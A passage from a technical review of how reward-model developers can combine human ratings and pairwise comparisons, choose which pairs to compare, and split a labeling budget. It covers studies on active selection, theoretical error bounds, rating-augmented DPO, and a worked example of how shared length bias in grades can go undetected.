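The threshold model, with R as the utility, can give the probability of each rating. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, allows for such a substitution, since users can start from demonstrations or other data collected in advance. With such ratings, the theorem supports finishing the batch before choosing any pairs, subject to the same doubts about greedy choice.

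Ratings are active when the developer uses the current model to choose which items people rate, for example new responses whose quality the model can't predict. Earlier comparisons can then improve the choice of ratings, just as earlier ratings can improve the choice of comparisons, so the theorem doesn't settle which should come first. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the best order of several active sources may depend on how informative and costly each one is. The developer could calculate the information per unit of cost for every possible rating and comparison, and ask for whichever offers the most. This may mean switching between ratings and comparisons more than once.

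People who have just compared many pairs may also rate more consistently than newcomers, because they have seen how good and how bad the items can be. That would be a reason to begin with a few comparisons, but the theorem excludes this effect by assuming that passive data are equally useful whenever they are collected.

If the comparisons are passive too, the order in which people give the labels doesn't change the total information. This applies to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues didn't use the ratings to choose pairs. Any benefit from putting ratings first must then come from how the network trains.

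The theorem also assumes that the number of labels of each kind is fixed. A developer who has decided on 1,000 ratings and 200 comparisons can use it to argue for collecting the ratings first. It doesn't show whether 500 ratings and 450 comparisons, which would cost the same if a comparison costs twice as much as a rating, would produce a better reward model.

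## Which pairs should be compared, and how should the budget be split?

The hypothetical developer with four responses to each of 250 prompts could form 1,500 pairs but had the budget for people to compare only 200, and chose those with the smallest gaps in score. Some simpler rules for choosing pairs need no reward model. Others are more elaborate and also determine when to switch from rating to comparing.

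### Comparing only ties

One simple rule is to request a comparison only when a person has given two items the same grade. Dery (2024), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, used it with university students who graded their classmates' presentations on a five-level scale from "Needs improvement" to "Outstanding". Students grade each other generously. In one session, the median grade was "Outstanding" for six of the ten projects and "Very Good" for the other four, so it was hard to tell from the grades alone which project was best.

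When a student gives a project a grade they have already used, Dery's app has them compare it with the lowest-placed project of that grade. If the new project loses, it goes just below that one. If it wins, the student compares it with the next project up, and so on until it loses or reaches the top of its grade. Suppose a student gives four projects a 5, a 4, a 5 and a 5, in that order. The project with the 4 needs no comparisons. The third project beats the first. The fourth beats the first and then loses to the third. These three comparisons put all four projects in order, whereas comparing every pair would take six.

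The 244 students in the study each judged 8 to 12 projects. Depending on the session, they made 6.5 to 14.6 comparisons on average, 62 to 77 per cent fewer than if they had compared every pair. But ranking doesn't require comparing every pair. An efficient sorting method can order ten projects with about 22 comparisons and no grades, while students with ten projects made 11 to 14 comparisons and also gave ten grades. If a grade takes half as much effort as a comparison, their total effort was equivalent to 16 to 19 comparisons, so the saving over sorting is smaller.

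To combine the students' judgments, Dery sorted the projects by median grade and used the comparisons to order projects with equal medians. The final rankings had fewer ties than rankings from grades alone, especially when few students took part. The study had no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show that the new order was more accurate.

The rule relies on every difference in grade being correct. A student who gives one project a 5 and another a 4 never has to compare them, even if they would choose the second on reflection.

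### Comparing only the top of the pool

Ties between bad items are often not worth breaking. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) compared only the items with the best grades. It used passages that 42 automatic search systems had returned in a 2019 evaluation run by TREC, a long-running series of tests for search technology. Assessors had already graded 29,350 passages from 0 to 4 for how well they answered 173 questions. For the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", 55 passages had the top grade, although one listed nine kinds of food and another was about broccolini and mentioned iron only in a list of its nutrients.

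For each question, Clarke and his co-authors took all the passages with the highest grade. If there were fewer than five, they added passages from the next grade down, one grade at a time, until they had at least five. This left 2,673 candidates, about 9 per cent of the original passages. If a question had more than nine candidates, they paired each one at random with seven or eight others, had crowdworkers choose the better passage in each pair, and dropped the candidates that didn't win a majority. They repeated this, removing about half the candidates each round, until nine or fewer were left. Crowdworkers then compared every remaining pair, and the five passages with the most wins became the top five. At that rate, a question with 55 candidates needs roughly 360 comparisons, compared with 1,485 if every pair were judged.

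The whole exercise took 15,349 comparisons, including some pilot work and discarded answers, and cost $3,879.60, or about 25 cents per comparison. That is roughly one comparison for every two grades. Clarke and colleagues estimate that a knockout tournament would need at most 5,429 comparisons if a few reliable assessors replaced the crowdworkers. They also suggest that three grades would be enough if grading only had to find candidates: the passage answers the question, gives related information, or is irrelevant. This would speed up grading but leave more passages to compare.

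The comparisons revealed differences between search systems that the grades had missed. On the standard score, which is based on grades, a system that used the language model BERT beat a traditional keyword system by 15 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Clarke and colleagues then scored each system by how closely its results matched an ideal ranking, with the crowdworkers' top five first and the other passages below them in order of grade. The BERT system's lead grew to 97 per cent (p < 0.000001). The new scoring method alone doesn't explain this, because when the ideal ranking came only from grades, the method found a significant difference between 71.0 per cent of pairs of systems, about the same as the standard score's 71.7 per cent. Adding the comparisons raised the share to 76.5 per cent.

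The grading pass probably also excluded some good answers. For nearly a third of the questions, the crowdworkers' favourite passage had a lower grade than some other candidate. Lower-graded passages were candidates only when fewer than five passages had the top grade, so for the other questions they were excluded however good they were. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards, since the crowdworkers hadn't given the grades themselves. Even so, the disagreement is a reason to include a few pairs of answers from just either side of a grade boundary.

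People can also disagree about which item is best. Clarke and colleagues compared passages themselves to find the best one for each question. Their choice matched the crowdworkers' for only 36 per cent of questions, but it was in the crowdworkers' top five for 82 per cent. So comparisons identified a good group of passages more reliably than a single best one.

In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) studied an even coarser label. In MS MARCO, a large search dataset, assessors had usually marked just one passage per query as containing an answer. For 5,112 queries, a neural search system ranked a different passage first, and crowdworkers preferred that passage 59 per cent of the time. Arabzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping track of the best known answer and comparing each new candidate only with that one. This could suit a developer whose policy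 keeps producing better responses, because each new response needs only one comparison, but one mistaken choice would discard the better answer.

### Choosing the best few

None of these rules determines how many ratings to collect before comparing. Goldberger and Rudi study this question directly, using an algorithm that decides after every answer whether to ask for a rating or a comparison next, and of which items. The algorithm aims to select the best k items from a pool within a fixed budget.

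The algorithm's selection is judged by its opportunity cost, which is the total utility of the true best k items minus that of the selected items. If the two best items have utilities of 6 and 5, selecting items with utilities of 6 and 4.8 has an opportunity cost of 0.2, while selecting items with utilities of 6 and −1 has an opportunity cost of 6. A test of whether the selection was exactly right would count both as equal failures. Because the true utilities are unknown, the algorithm starts with a normal distribution for each item's utility and updates these distributions after each answer, using the shared-utility model. During the process, it uses the current distributions to calculate the expected opportunity cost. At the end, it selects the k items with the highest estimated utilities.

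Finding the best series of questions is intractable here too, so a common shortcut, the knowledge gradient, is to choose the question that would most improve the selection if no more questions followed.

This shortcut often fails when answers have only two possible values. Suppose an algorithm has to pick the better of two items, A and B. It estimates A's utility at 3 and B's at 1, each with a standard deviation of 1.4. There is a 16 per cent chance that B is really better, so comparing them would be useful. If B wins, though, the estimates move only to 2.17 for A and 1.83 for B, and the algorithm would still select A. Since neither answer can change the selection, the knowledge gradient gives the comparison a value of zero. Two wins for B would reverse the choice, but the knowledge gradient measures only the effect of the next answer. When every available question has a value of zero, the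 knowledge gradient can't rank them, and the algorithm has to use some other rule, such as picking at random.

### Reducing uncertainty near the cutoff

Goldberger and Rudi's solution is to measure how much the current selection could be wrong, and to ask the question that should reduce this the most. They draw a cutoff, a, that k items are expected to exceed, and calculate

mismatch loss = sum over selected items of E[max(0, a − θi)] + sum over the other items of E[max(0, θi − a)]

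where θi is the utility of item i and E is the average over what the algorithm still considers possible. A selected item adds to the loss if it might lie below the cutoff, and any other item adds to it if it might lie above.

The cutoff moves with the utilities of the items near it. In the example with two items, it is halfway between their true utilities. If B is really better, A falls short of the cutoff by half the difference and B exceeds it by the other half. The mismatch loss is therefore the average amount by which B might be better, which is 0.17 and equals the expected opportunity cost. With more items the two usually differ, but Goldberger and Rudi prove that the mismatch loss is never smaller than the expected opportunity cost, so keeping the mismatch loss low keeps the expected opportunity cost low too.

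To value a question, the algorithm holds the estimates fixed and calculates how much the answer should reduce their uncertainty. A comparison of A and B should remove about 24 per cent of the variance of the difference between them, which lowers the mismatch loss from 0.17 to 0.11. The comparison now has a positive value, although its answer can't change the selection. The algorithm divides each question's value by its cost and asks the question with the highest ratio.

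Most of the possible reduction in loss comes from items near the cutoff. An item estimated to be exactly at the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 1, adds 0.40 to the loss, and halving its standard deviation reduces the loss by 0.20. An item 2 units away with the same standard deviation adds only 0.008, so further questions about it can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

An answer can also change the estimates of items that weren't in the question. Suppose A has beaten B and C has beaten D. If B then beats C, B's estimate rises and raises A's, while C's estimate falls and lowers D's. A later rating of B would also affect the estimates of the other three. The algorithm includes these indirect effects when it calculates a question's value.

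Reducing uncertainty for the sake of later questions is pointless when few questions are left, so the algorithm switches to the knowledge gradient near the end of the budget. Goldberger and Rudi choose the switching point by simulating the process in advance. In a setting with 40 items, the switch came after 95 per cent of the budget had been used.

### How the budget divided itself

Goldberger and Rudi simulated pools of 10 to 160 items, from which the algorithm had to select anywhere from one item to a tenth of the pool. As stated earlier, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was 75 per cent accurate, while a comparison was 85 per cent accurate and cost as much as two or three ratings. The budget was enough for four ratings per item. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of the 24 resulting settings.

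The algorithm started with ratings, although nothing in its design requires that order. With 40 items, two places to fill and each comparison using 3 units of the budget, it spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings. It spread them almost evenly over the pool at first, then concentrated on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between items near the cutoff.

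Goldberger and Rudi then restricted the algorithm to either ratings or comparisons. With ratings alone, the opportunity cost was 1.34 to 15.9 times as high as with both. Comparisons alone did much better, and did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each comparison used as much as three ratings, the opportunity cost rose by 57 to 167 per cent with comparisons alone, depending on the setting, but by only 43 to 88 per cent with the mixture, because the algorithm could replace some comparisons with ratings.

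The case for a coarse phase therefore depends heavily on how much more effort a comparison takes than a rating. Comparing two unread answers from a language model takes roughly as much effort as two ratings, as estimated earlier, and at that ratio the simulations give little reason to collect ratings just to find the best items. The case is stronger if a comparison takes much more effort than a quick thumbs-up, or if the developer already has the ratings.

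Goldberger and Rudi also tested a two-phase schedule, in which the algorithm spent the first half of the budget only on ratings and the second half only on comparisons. With 40 items and comparisons that each use three times as much of the budget as a rating, that means 80 ratings and about 26 comparisons. This schedule did worse than letting the algorithm mix the two freely in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29 per cent. It did better in the other two, by 5.5 and 8.6 per cent, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

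A loss of up to 29 per cent is modest compared with the effect of choosing questions badly. When the algorithm used the knowledge gradient and switched to Goldberger and Rudi's rule only when it got stuck, the opportunity cost was higher in 23 of 24 settings, by more than 30 per cent in 16 of them and by 281 per cent in the worst. So getting stuck is only part of the problem with looking one step ahead. The knowledge gradient had the better selection early on, because it always asked questions that could improve the selection immediately. Goldberger and Rudi's rule overtook it around the middle of the budget by using what it had learned about where the cutoff lay.

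They also tested RateRank, an earlier method for crowdsourced selection that combines ratings with rankings. Their slightly modified version chooses the question expected to provide the most information, per unit of cost, about which items belong in the top k, and it also looks only one step ahead. Its opportunity cost was 1.7 to 12 times the new algorithm's. RateRank was too slow to test on more than 40 items.

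A developer who wants a simple plan could therefore start with an even split and put more effort into choosing the right items. But Goldberger and Rudi warn that a fixed split can do much worse under other prices and accuracies.

### Wrong assumptions and large batches

To plan its questions, the algorithm needs to know how accurate people are. Most of the wrong assumptions that Goldberger and Rudi tested did limited harm. The exceptions came when people were more accurate than the algorithm assumed, at 85 per cent for ratings and 90 per cent for comparisons. In those cases, the opportunity cost was 41 per cent higher with 80 items, and 74 per cent higher with 160, than if the algorithm had known the true accuracies.

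The damage came from moving on to comparisons too early. An item one standard deviation above the average got a thumbs-up 97.5 per cent of the time, but the algorithm was using a figure of 84 per cent. When several items got repeated thumbs-ups, it overestimated the probability that they were among the best and started comparing them before it had rated enough of the others. It later had to go back to rating. With the correct accuracies and 80 items, it spent almost none of the first half of the budget on comparisons and almost all of the last three-eighths on them. Accurate ratings therefore favour a long coarse phase followed by a sharp switch to comparisons. When people were less accurate than assumed, at 65 and 75 per cent, the wrong assumption did no harm.

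Few developers can wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Goldberger and Rudi also tested a version that picks a whole batch at once. After adding each question to the batch, this version lowers its uncertainty estimate by the reduction expected from the answer, then picks the next question. Otherwise the batch would contain many questions about the same few items. Choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps causes the same problem. If three responses to a prompt have nearly equal scores, all three pairs are chosen, although two comparisons are often enough to order them.

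The opportunity cost was 5 to 8 per cent higher with 32 batches than with one question at a time, and 31 to 145 per cent higher with four batches. A schedule that collects all the ratings and then all the comparisons has only two batches, so the increase would probably be larger. The results for the half-and-half schedule don't measure this increase, because each question was still chosen after the previous answer came in. Splitting the refinement phase into several rounds, and updating the scores after each, should undo part of the increase.

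### From a list of items to a reward model

All these results come from simulated people. Their answers follow the model that the algorithm assumes, except in the tests with wrong assumptions. The task also differs from training a reward model in ways that affect how the budget should be split.

In the simulations, each item has its own utility. Until comparisons link two items, a rating of one gives no information about the other, so every item has to be rated or compared. A neural reward model generalises from the text or the trajectory, so it can give a reasonable score to a response that nobody has rated, and it may need far fewer than the half-and-half schedule's two ratings per item. With such a model, the most useful question may be about an item that is far from the cutoff but resembles many others.

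Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm also has a different purpose. It can ignore the order of the items it rejects, but a reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, including poor responses early in training and new kinds of responses later on. Focusing on the top responses makes sense for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, the reward model also needs to tell a poor response from a mediocre one, although ratings may be enough for that.

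The simulations also allow a comparison between any two items. This suits robotics, where a person can compare any two attempts at the same task. With language models, people normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with four responses per prompt is a large collection of four-item pools. The main argument against comparing from the start was the risk of wasting a comparison on two items that turn out to be irrelevant, and that risk is smaller in such small pools.

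### Choosing pairs for a reward model

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how to choose pairs for a reward model that does generalise. Their method uses only comparisons, without a coarse phase. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights are learned, so comparing one pair also improves the predictions for others.

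For each pair, the method calculates the gap between the two predicted scores and a margin of error for that gap. The margin is large if few earlier comparisons involved a similar difference between responses. If the gap is larger than the margin, the model already knows with high confidence which response is better. The method picks the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated gap

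This is how much the margin would have to shrink before the order of the two responses was clear. The table shows three invented pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Range for the true gap | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 to 1.7 | 0.7 |

A rule that selects the pair with the most uncertain gap would pick P, although its order is already clear. A rule that selects the pair with the smallest gap would pick Q, although the model predicts with fairly high confidence that the two responses are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun's rule picks R, whose order is unclear and whose true gap could be large.

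They prove this can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and comparing one gives no information about the others. The true gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule that always picks the most uncertain gap spreads its comparisons almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one requires. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about 100/0.1², or 10,000 comparisons. Zhao and Jun's rule stops comparing a pair once its order is clear, so it takes about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

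Half of those 200 comparisons go to the one pair that is almost a tie. With a gap of 0.1, people choose the better response only 52 per cent of the time, so a mistake there would hardly matter. Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly, however small the gap, whereas opportunity cost weights each mistake by its size. It would make sense for a developer with a limited budget to stop comparing a pair once the gap is certain to be small. Zhao and Jun leave open how errors in the reward model affect the policy trained on it.

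Zhao and Jun tested their rule on a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, collected by Anthropic. They used a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, picked pairs in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule gave consistently higher accuracy on held-out pairs than five other methods, including random choice. A method that only reduces overall uncertainty did well early on but then improved little. Choosing the pairs with the smallest gap started slowly and nearly caught up by the end. Zhao and Jun's rule combines the strengths of both. At first, the margins of error are large and dominate the choice, so the rule picks pairs that cover many kinds of difference. As the margins shrink, the gaps matter more, and the rule picks closer pairs. A schedule can therefore go from coarse to fine even when it uses only comparisons.

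They also used the trained reward models for best-of-8 sampling on 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, their rule led to better choices than any of the five alternatives at each of three label budgets, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing only the closest pairs can teach the model too little about the others, as a simulation shows. Of 100 artificial pairs, 60 had a large gap and 40 a small one, and the 40 close pairs all involved the same kind of difference between responses. The smallest-gap rule mostly chose these 40 pairs, so its labels gave a lot of information about that one difference and little about the others. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs with certainty than any other method. (Zhao and Jun's algorithm did best, but the version used here was more elaborate and planned a whole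 round of questions at once.) Ratings would reduce this danger in a two-phase schedule, because the model would already have learned about the clear pairs from them.

A developer who has finished a coarse phase could adapt the rule by calculating the initial gaps and margins from the ratings. The 200 comparisons in the hypothetical schedule would then go to pairs whose order the ratings left uncertain, rather than simply to those with the most similar scores. Zhao and Jun didn't test this. Their margin formula also requires a frozen network, so a developer who trains the whole network would need another measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several reward models trained on the same ratings.

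## Under what conditions do two kinds of label beat one?

Combining ratings and comparisons makes sense when each provides information that is hard to get from the other. Comparisons order close items well, but when one item is much better, almost everyone picks it, so comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. Ratings show roughly how large that gap is. Several theorems make this precise, though most assume that people's errors are random.

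### How noisy can ratings be?

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the argument that comparisons are never needed assumes people make the same errors when they rate as when they compare. Under that assumption, two ratings would be at least as informative as a comparison, because the comparison can be derived from the ratings and processing data can't add information to it.

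In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption on seven tasks, each with 100 crowdworkers. Some workers estimated a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and others picked the larger item in each pair. In all five tasks with known answers, direct choices were wrong less often than choices derived from the estimates. For three tasks, the researchers also repeatedly drew five workers from each group and combined their answers into a score for every item.

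| | Spelling mistakes in a text | Distance between cities | Pitch of a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices, made directly | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Wrong choices, derived from estimates | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Squared error of scores from comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error of scores from estimates | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Rank agreement with the truth, comparisons | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
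| Rank agreement with the truth, estimates | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Comparisons always gave the better ranking. For spelling, where comparisons were only slightly more reliable than estimates, the squared errors were about equal. The squared errors make comparisons look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers first rescaled all the scores to the range of the true values, and that range can't be learned from comparisons alone.

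Shah and colleagues also compare the two methods in theory. A rating is an item's utility plus random noise with standard deviation σr. In a comparison, the noise is added to the difference between two utilities and has standard deviation σc. If people spread n judgments evenly over d items, or over all pairs of them, the lowest average squared error that any method can guarantee is

ratings: dσr²/n

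comparisons: between 0.0008q × dσc²/n and (5/q²) × dσc²/n

where q = Φ(2B/σc)(1 − Φ(2B/σc)) and all utilities lie between −B and B. Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so a larger budget doesn't change which method is better. Only the noise and the range of utilities matter.

The bounds are too loose to settle most real cases. Since q is never above 0.25, the theorem guarantees a win for comparisons only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy, and a win for ratings only if they are at least 70 times less noisy. The noise ratios that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured for images and video, from 0.8 to 1.5, are far inside the range where it guarantees neither.

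The factor q is still informative because it approaches zero when utilities are far apart relative to the noise, and the upper bound for comparisons then becomes very large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better item 99.75 per cent of the time when the score gap is 6 and 99.91 per cent of the time when it is 7. Telling these gaps apart would take thousands of comparisons.

The choice of pairs matters too. If comparisons link the items well, the bound on the total squared error grows as d²σc²/n. If the items form two groups with only one pair between them, the bound grows as d³σc²/n, which is about 100 times as large for 100 items. A refinement phase that compares only items with similar scores tends to produce poorly linked groups. Ratings can connect these groups because all ratings refer to the same threshold.

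### When mistakes at the top matter most

In the basic simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity*, a mixture of ratings and comparisons was no better than comparisons alone. In these simulations, ratings and comparisons cost the same, the pairs were random, and all 100 items counted equally towards accuracy. The researchers then looked for a setting where a mixture would help. They let the best items differ widely in utility, weighted each item's accuracy by e^θ, where θ is the item's utility, and used the ratings to choose the pairs. The chance of comparing items a and b was proportional to e^(sa + sb), where sa and sb are their estimated scores, so most comparisons were between highly rated items.

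In this setting, a mixture of ratings and comparisons was consistently best. In one version, items belonged to five known clusters and a comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings. The weighted correlation with the true scores was above 0.9 for a mixture and about 0.6 for either label alone. Any split that gave each label at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well. Comparisons helped because ratings barely separate the best items. But this version had a budget of 100,000 units, enough for 1,000 ratings per item, and the gains were smaller with smaller budgets.

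### Comparisons for the order, ratings for the scale

*Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) reverses the usual roles of the two kinds of label, using comparisons to order a large collection of items and a few numerical labels to fix the scale.

Their method sorts n items and collects noisy numerical labels for m of them, picked at random. It then adjusts the labels as little as possible so that they never fall as the rank rises. Each unlabelled item gets the value of the nearest labelled item below it, and a new item gets the value of the most similar item in the collection. If similar items have similar values and the order is correct, the average squared error is at most about

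m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d)

where d is now the number of features that describe an item. With labels alone, the best achievable error is about m^(−2/(2+d)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 with 10 features takes a million labels if the items are unsorted. If they are sorted, 32 labels and 100,000 items reduce each term of the error to 0.1. Sorting reduces the number of labels needed because they only have to fit a rising curve along the ranking, however many features there are. But sorting 100,000 items takes about 1.7 million comparisons, so the method is worthwhile only if comparisons are much cheaper than labels or the ranking already exists.

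Errors in the ranking limit the method. If the ranking puts a fraction ν of the pairs in the wrong order, the error bound rises by about √ν. One wrong pair in a hundred could therefore add 0.1, which more labels wouldn't remove. Xu and colleagues suggest also fitting a model without the ranking and keeping whichever model does better on held-out labels.

Comparisons are more efficient if the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in DemPref. Doubling every weight doesn't change which of two items is better, so comparisons can determine the relative weights but not their overall size, which a few labels can supply. With m labels, d features and n now the number of comparisons, the squared error falls roughly as 1/m + e^(−n/d) if the comparisons are well chosen and nearly error-free, while labels alone give d/m. For 1,000 features and an error of 0.01, this means about 100 labels and 4,600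 comparisons instead of 100,000 labels. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers both estimate and compare Airbnb prices, and found that combining the answers was significantly more accurate than using estimates alone for the same amount of the workers' time.

*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studies the same combination for yes-or-no labels, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Once comparisons have put the items in order, labels are needed only to locate the point where thumbs-down changes to thumbs-up. For 1,000 items and error-free answers, repeatedly halving the range finds that point with about ten labels.

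These results show that ratings don't have to come first. Early ratings help in choosing which pairs to compare, but if comparisons are cheap and ratings are needed only to set the scale, a few at the end are enough. Best-of-N sampling may not need even those, because it depends only on the order of responses to the same prompt. A fixed quality cut-off requires a scale, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

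### When a second stage of comparisons pays

Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons*, also collect labels first and comparisons second. They assume that an item's true value is a weighted sum of its features and that only s of the features matter. In the first stage, the lasso, a standard regression method, uses noisy numerical labels to find these features. In the second stage, people see two predictions for the same item and choose the one that seems closer to the truth. Their choices help to set each feature's weight. Unlike comparisons between two items, these choices also help to set the scale, because they show whether a prediction is too high or too low.

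The second stage uses probabilistic bisection. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of a weight and tests the median by asking people to choose between a slightly lower and a slightly higher value. It repeats the question until one answer has a clear lead, then moves probability towards the winning side. Suppose a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the algorithm treats each verdict as 70 per cent reliable. If the higher value wins, the upper half gets 70 per cent of the probability, and the next test is at the new median, 0.64.

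As the tested value approaches the true weight, the two options become closer in quality and people make more mistakes. Cao and Bayati assume that, at a distance x from the true weight, people choose correctly with probability at least 1/2 + cx^κ, where c is a constant. If κ is 0, people stay better than chance by at least a fixed amount at any distance. If κ is 1, their minimum advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to the distance.

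Let σ be the noise in a label, b the size of the smallest weight that matters, and ε the acceptable error. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that doesn't depend on ε, the number of judgments required is

labels alone: σ²s/ε²

labels, then comparisons: σ²/b² + s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ)

When ε is small, the second stage saves judgments if

σ²/s^κ > ε^(2−2κ)

The left side of the condition is the ratio of label noise to comparison accuracy. It is high when labels are noisy, few features matter, and people can still choose correctly between close options. The condition assumes that a label and a comparison cost the same.

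In the paper's simulations, 10 of 100 features mattered and the target error was 0.1 per weight, or about 0.32 for all ten together. With σ = 1, the condition predicts that comparisons are worth adding if κ is below 0.5. In the simulations they helped only below about 0.3, so the omitted constants matter. The limit rose to about 0.55 with σ = 2, and with σ = 5 comparisons helped at every κ tested.

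Whether the second stage is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on κ. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and a prediction's appeal falls in proportion to its error, κ is 1, the least favourable value the paper allows. The second stage is then worthwhile only if σ² is greater than about s. Cao and Bayati measured κ with crowdworkers who judged what percentage of a picture a polygon covered, and got 0.095. This strongly favours comparisons, but judging an area is much simpler than judging an answer. The first stage also has to find every feature that matters, because the second stage adjusts only the weights of the features it receives.

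### Adding rating gaps to the training objective

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, study a dataset in which every comparison comes with a rating gap, the winner's rating minus the loser's. They build on DPO, in which a response's score is τ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to produce it. If D is the winner's score minus the loser's and G is the rating gap, the losses are

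DPO: −ln σ(D)

RDPO: −ln σ(D − (τ/τ₁)G)

ML-RDPO: −ln σ(D) + (G − D)²/(2V)

σ is again the logistic function. RDPO is a version of the margin loss described earlier, with the rating gap as the margin. ML-RDPO adds a penalty when the score gap differs from the rating gap. Smaller values of the constants τ₁ and V give the ratings more weight.

Suppose a person prefers A to B, but B is rated higher by 1, so G is −1. With V = 1, the ML-RDPO loss for this pair is lowest at D = −0.4, so the policy would score B higher, which matches the ratings. With V = 10, the loss is lowest at D = 1.2, so the policy would score A higher, which matches the comparison.

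For ML-RDPO, Viano and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most about

√(C × min(e^R R², R² + V) / N)

where N is the number of pairs, R is the largest possible reward, and C depends on the set of possible policies and how well the data cover their responses. Without ratings, the guarantee includes the factor e^R, because comparisons say so little about large gaps. With R = 5 and V = 1, ratings reduce the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee about 140 times, from a factor of 3,710 to one of 26. With R = 1, the factor falls only from 2.7 to 2. These are upper limits, so the real saving may be smaller, but they suggest that ratings help most when items differ widely in quality.

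The guarantee for ML-RDPO assumes that errors in the rating gaps average out to zero, but the guarantee for RDPO does not. RDPO's bound depends on either the error of learning from comparisons alone or the average squared error of the rating gaps, whichever is smaller. Bad ratings therefore do no lasting harm, but only if the developer sets τ₁ according to how inaccurate the ratings are, which is usually unknown.

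Viano and colleagues tested the effect of this setting on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ratings from GPT-4. When they swapped the winner's and loser's ratings in up to 30 per cent of the pairs, RDPO quickly got worse at τ₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed at τ₁ = 1/10. With accurate ratings, RDPO was the best of the methods in three of six tests. The policies learned from ratings and comparisons at the same time, so the results don't show which should come first.

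### Comparisons from a rater of unknown quality

Developers sometimes inherit comparisons without knowing how good the rater was. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, start from such comparisons and then collect numerical scores. Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses the comparisons to form an initial probability distribution over reward functions. In each round, it draws a reward function at random from the current distribution, picks whichever of several responses has the highest reward under that function, receives a noisy score for that response, and updates the distribution.

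Two numbers describe the rater. Deliberateness, β, measures how consistently the rater chooses the response they prefer. Knowledgeability, λ, measures how close their preferences are to the true reward. The model assumes that the rater uses weights ϑ, which differ from the true weights θ by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. This error is the same in every comparison. When the algorithm fits both sets of weights, it adds the penalty

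(λ²/2) × ‖θ − ϑ‖²

A small λ lets the scores pull the estimate of θ away from the rater's preferences.

More comparisons make up for low deliberateness, but not for low knowledgeability. Even with unlimited comparisons, the algorithm would learn only what the rater wants, and only the later scores could correct for the rater's limited knowledge. The paper's theorem about how many comparisons are needed to find the best response avoids this problem by assuming that λ is infinite.

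In simulations with 10 responses and 100 rounds, as few as five comparisons from an inconsistent rater with nearly correct preferences reduced the reward lost through poor choices by 25 to 50 per cent. The algorithm also beat the alternatives when Agnihotri and colleagues gave it wrong values of β or λ, though each of these tests had only five runs.

### Random error and shared bias

The same distinction applies to coarse labels. Suppose people grade four answers to one prompt, and each grader adds 1.5 points to a long answer.

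| Answer | Length | True value | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | Short | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | Long | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| D | Long | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Each grade also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and for simplicity grades can be fractional. A is better than D, and the next table shows how often the average grades put them in the right order.

| Grades per answer | Random error only | Random error and length bias |
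|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 24% |
| 10 | 87% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.98% | Almost never |

More grades remove only random error, so a reward model trained on many of them would still learn their bias as if it were part of quality.

Now suppose the developer has the budget to compare two of the six pairs and picks the two with the smallest score gaps, A with B and C with D, which both have a gap of 0.4. The two answers in each pair are the same length, so the bias cancels out, and people mostly confirm the model's order. The refinement phase therefore makes the model look accurate, although the model has three of the other four pairs in the wrong order.

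The bias would show up in pairs of one long and one short answer. If the scores are in Bradley–Terry units, the model predicts that people will choose the long answer in about 80 per cent of these pairs. People who compare without the bias would choose it in only 48 per cent. In 25 comparisons, the long answer would then win about 12 times instead of the predicted 20, which is usually enough of a difference to reveal the problem.

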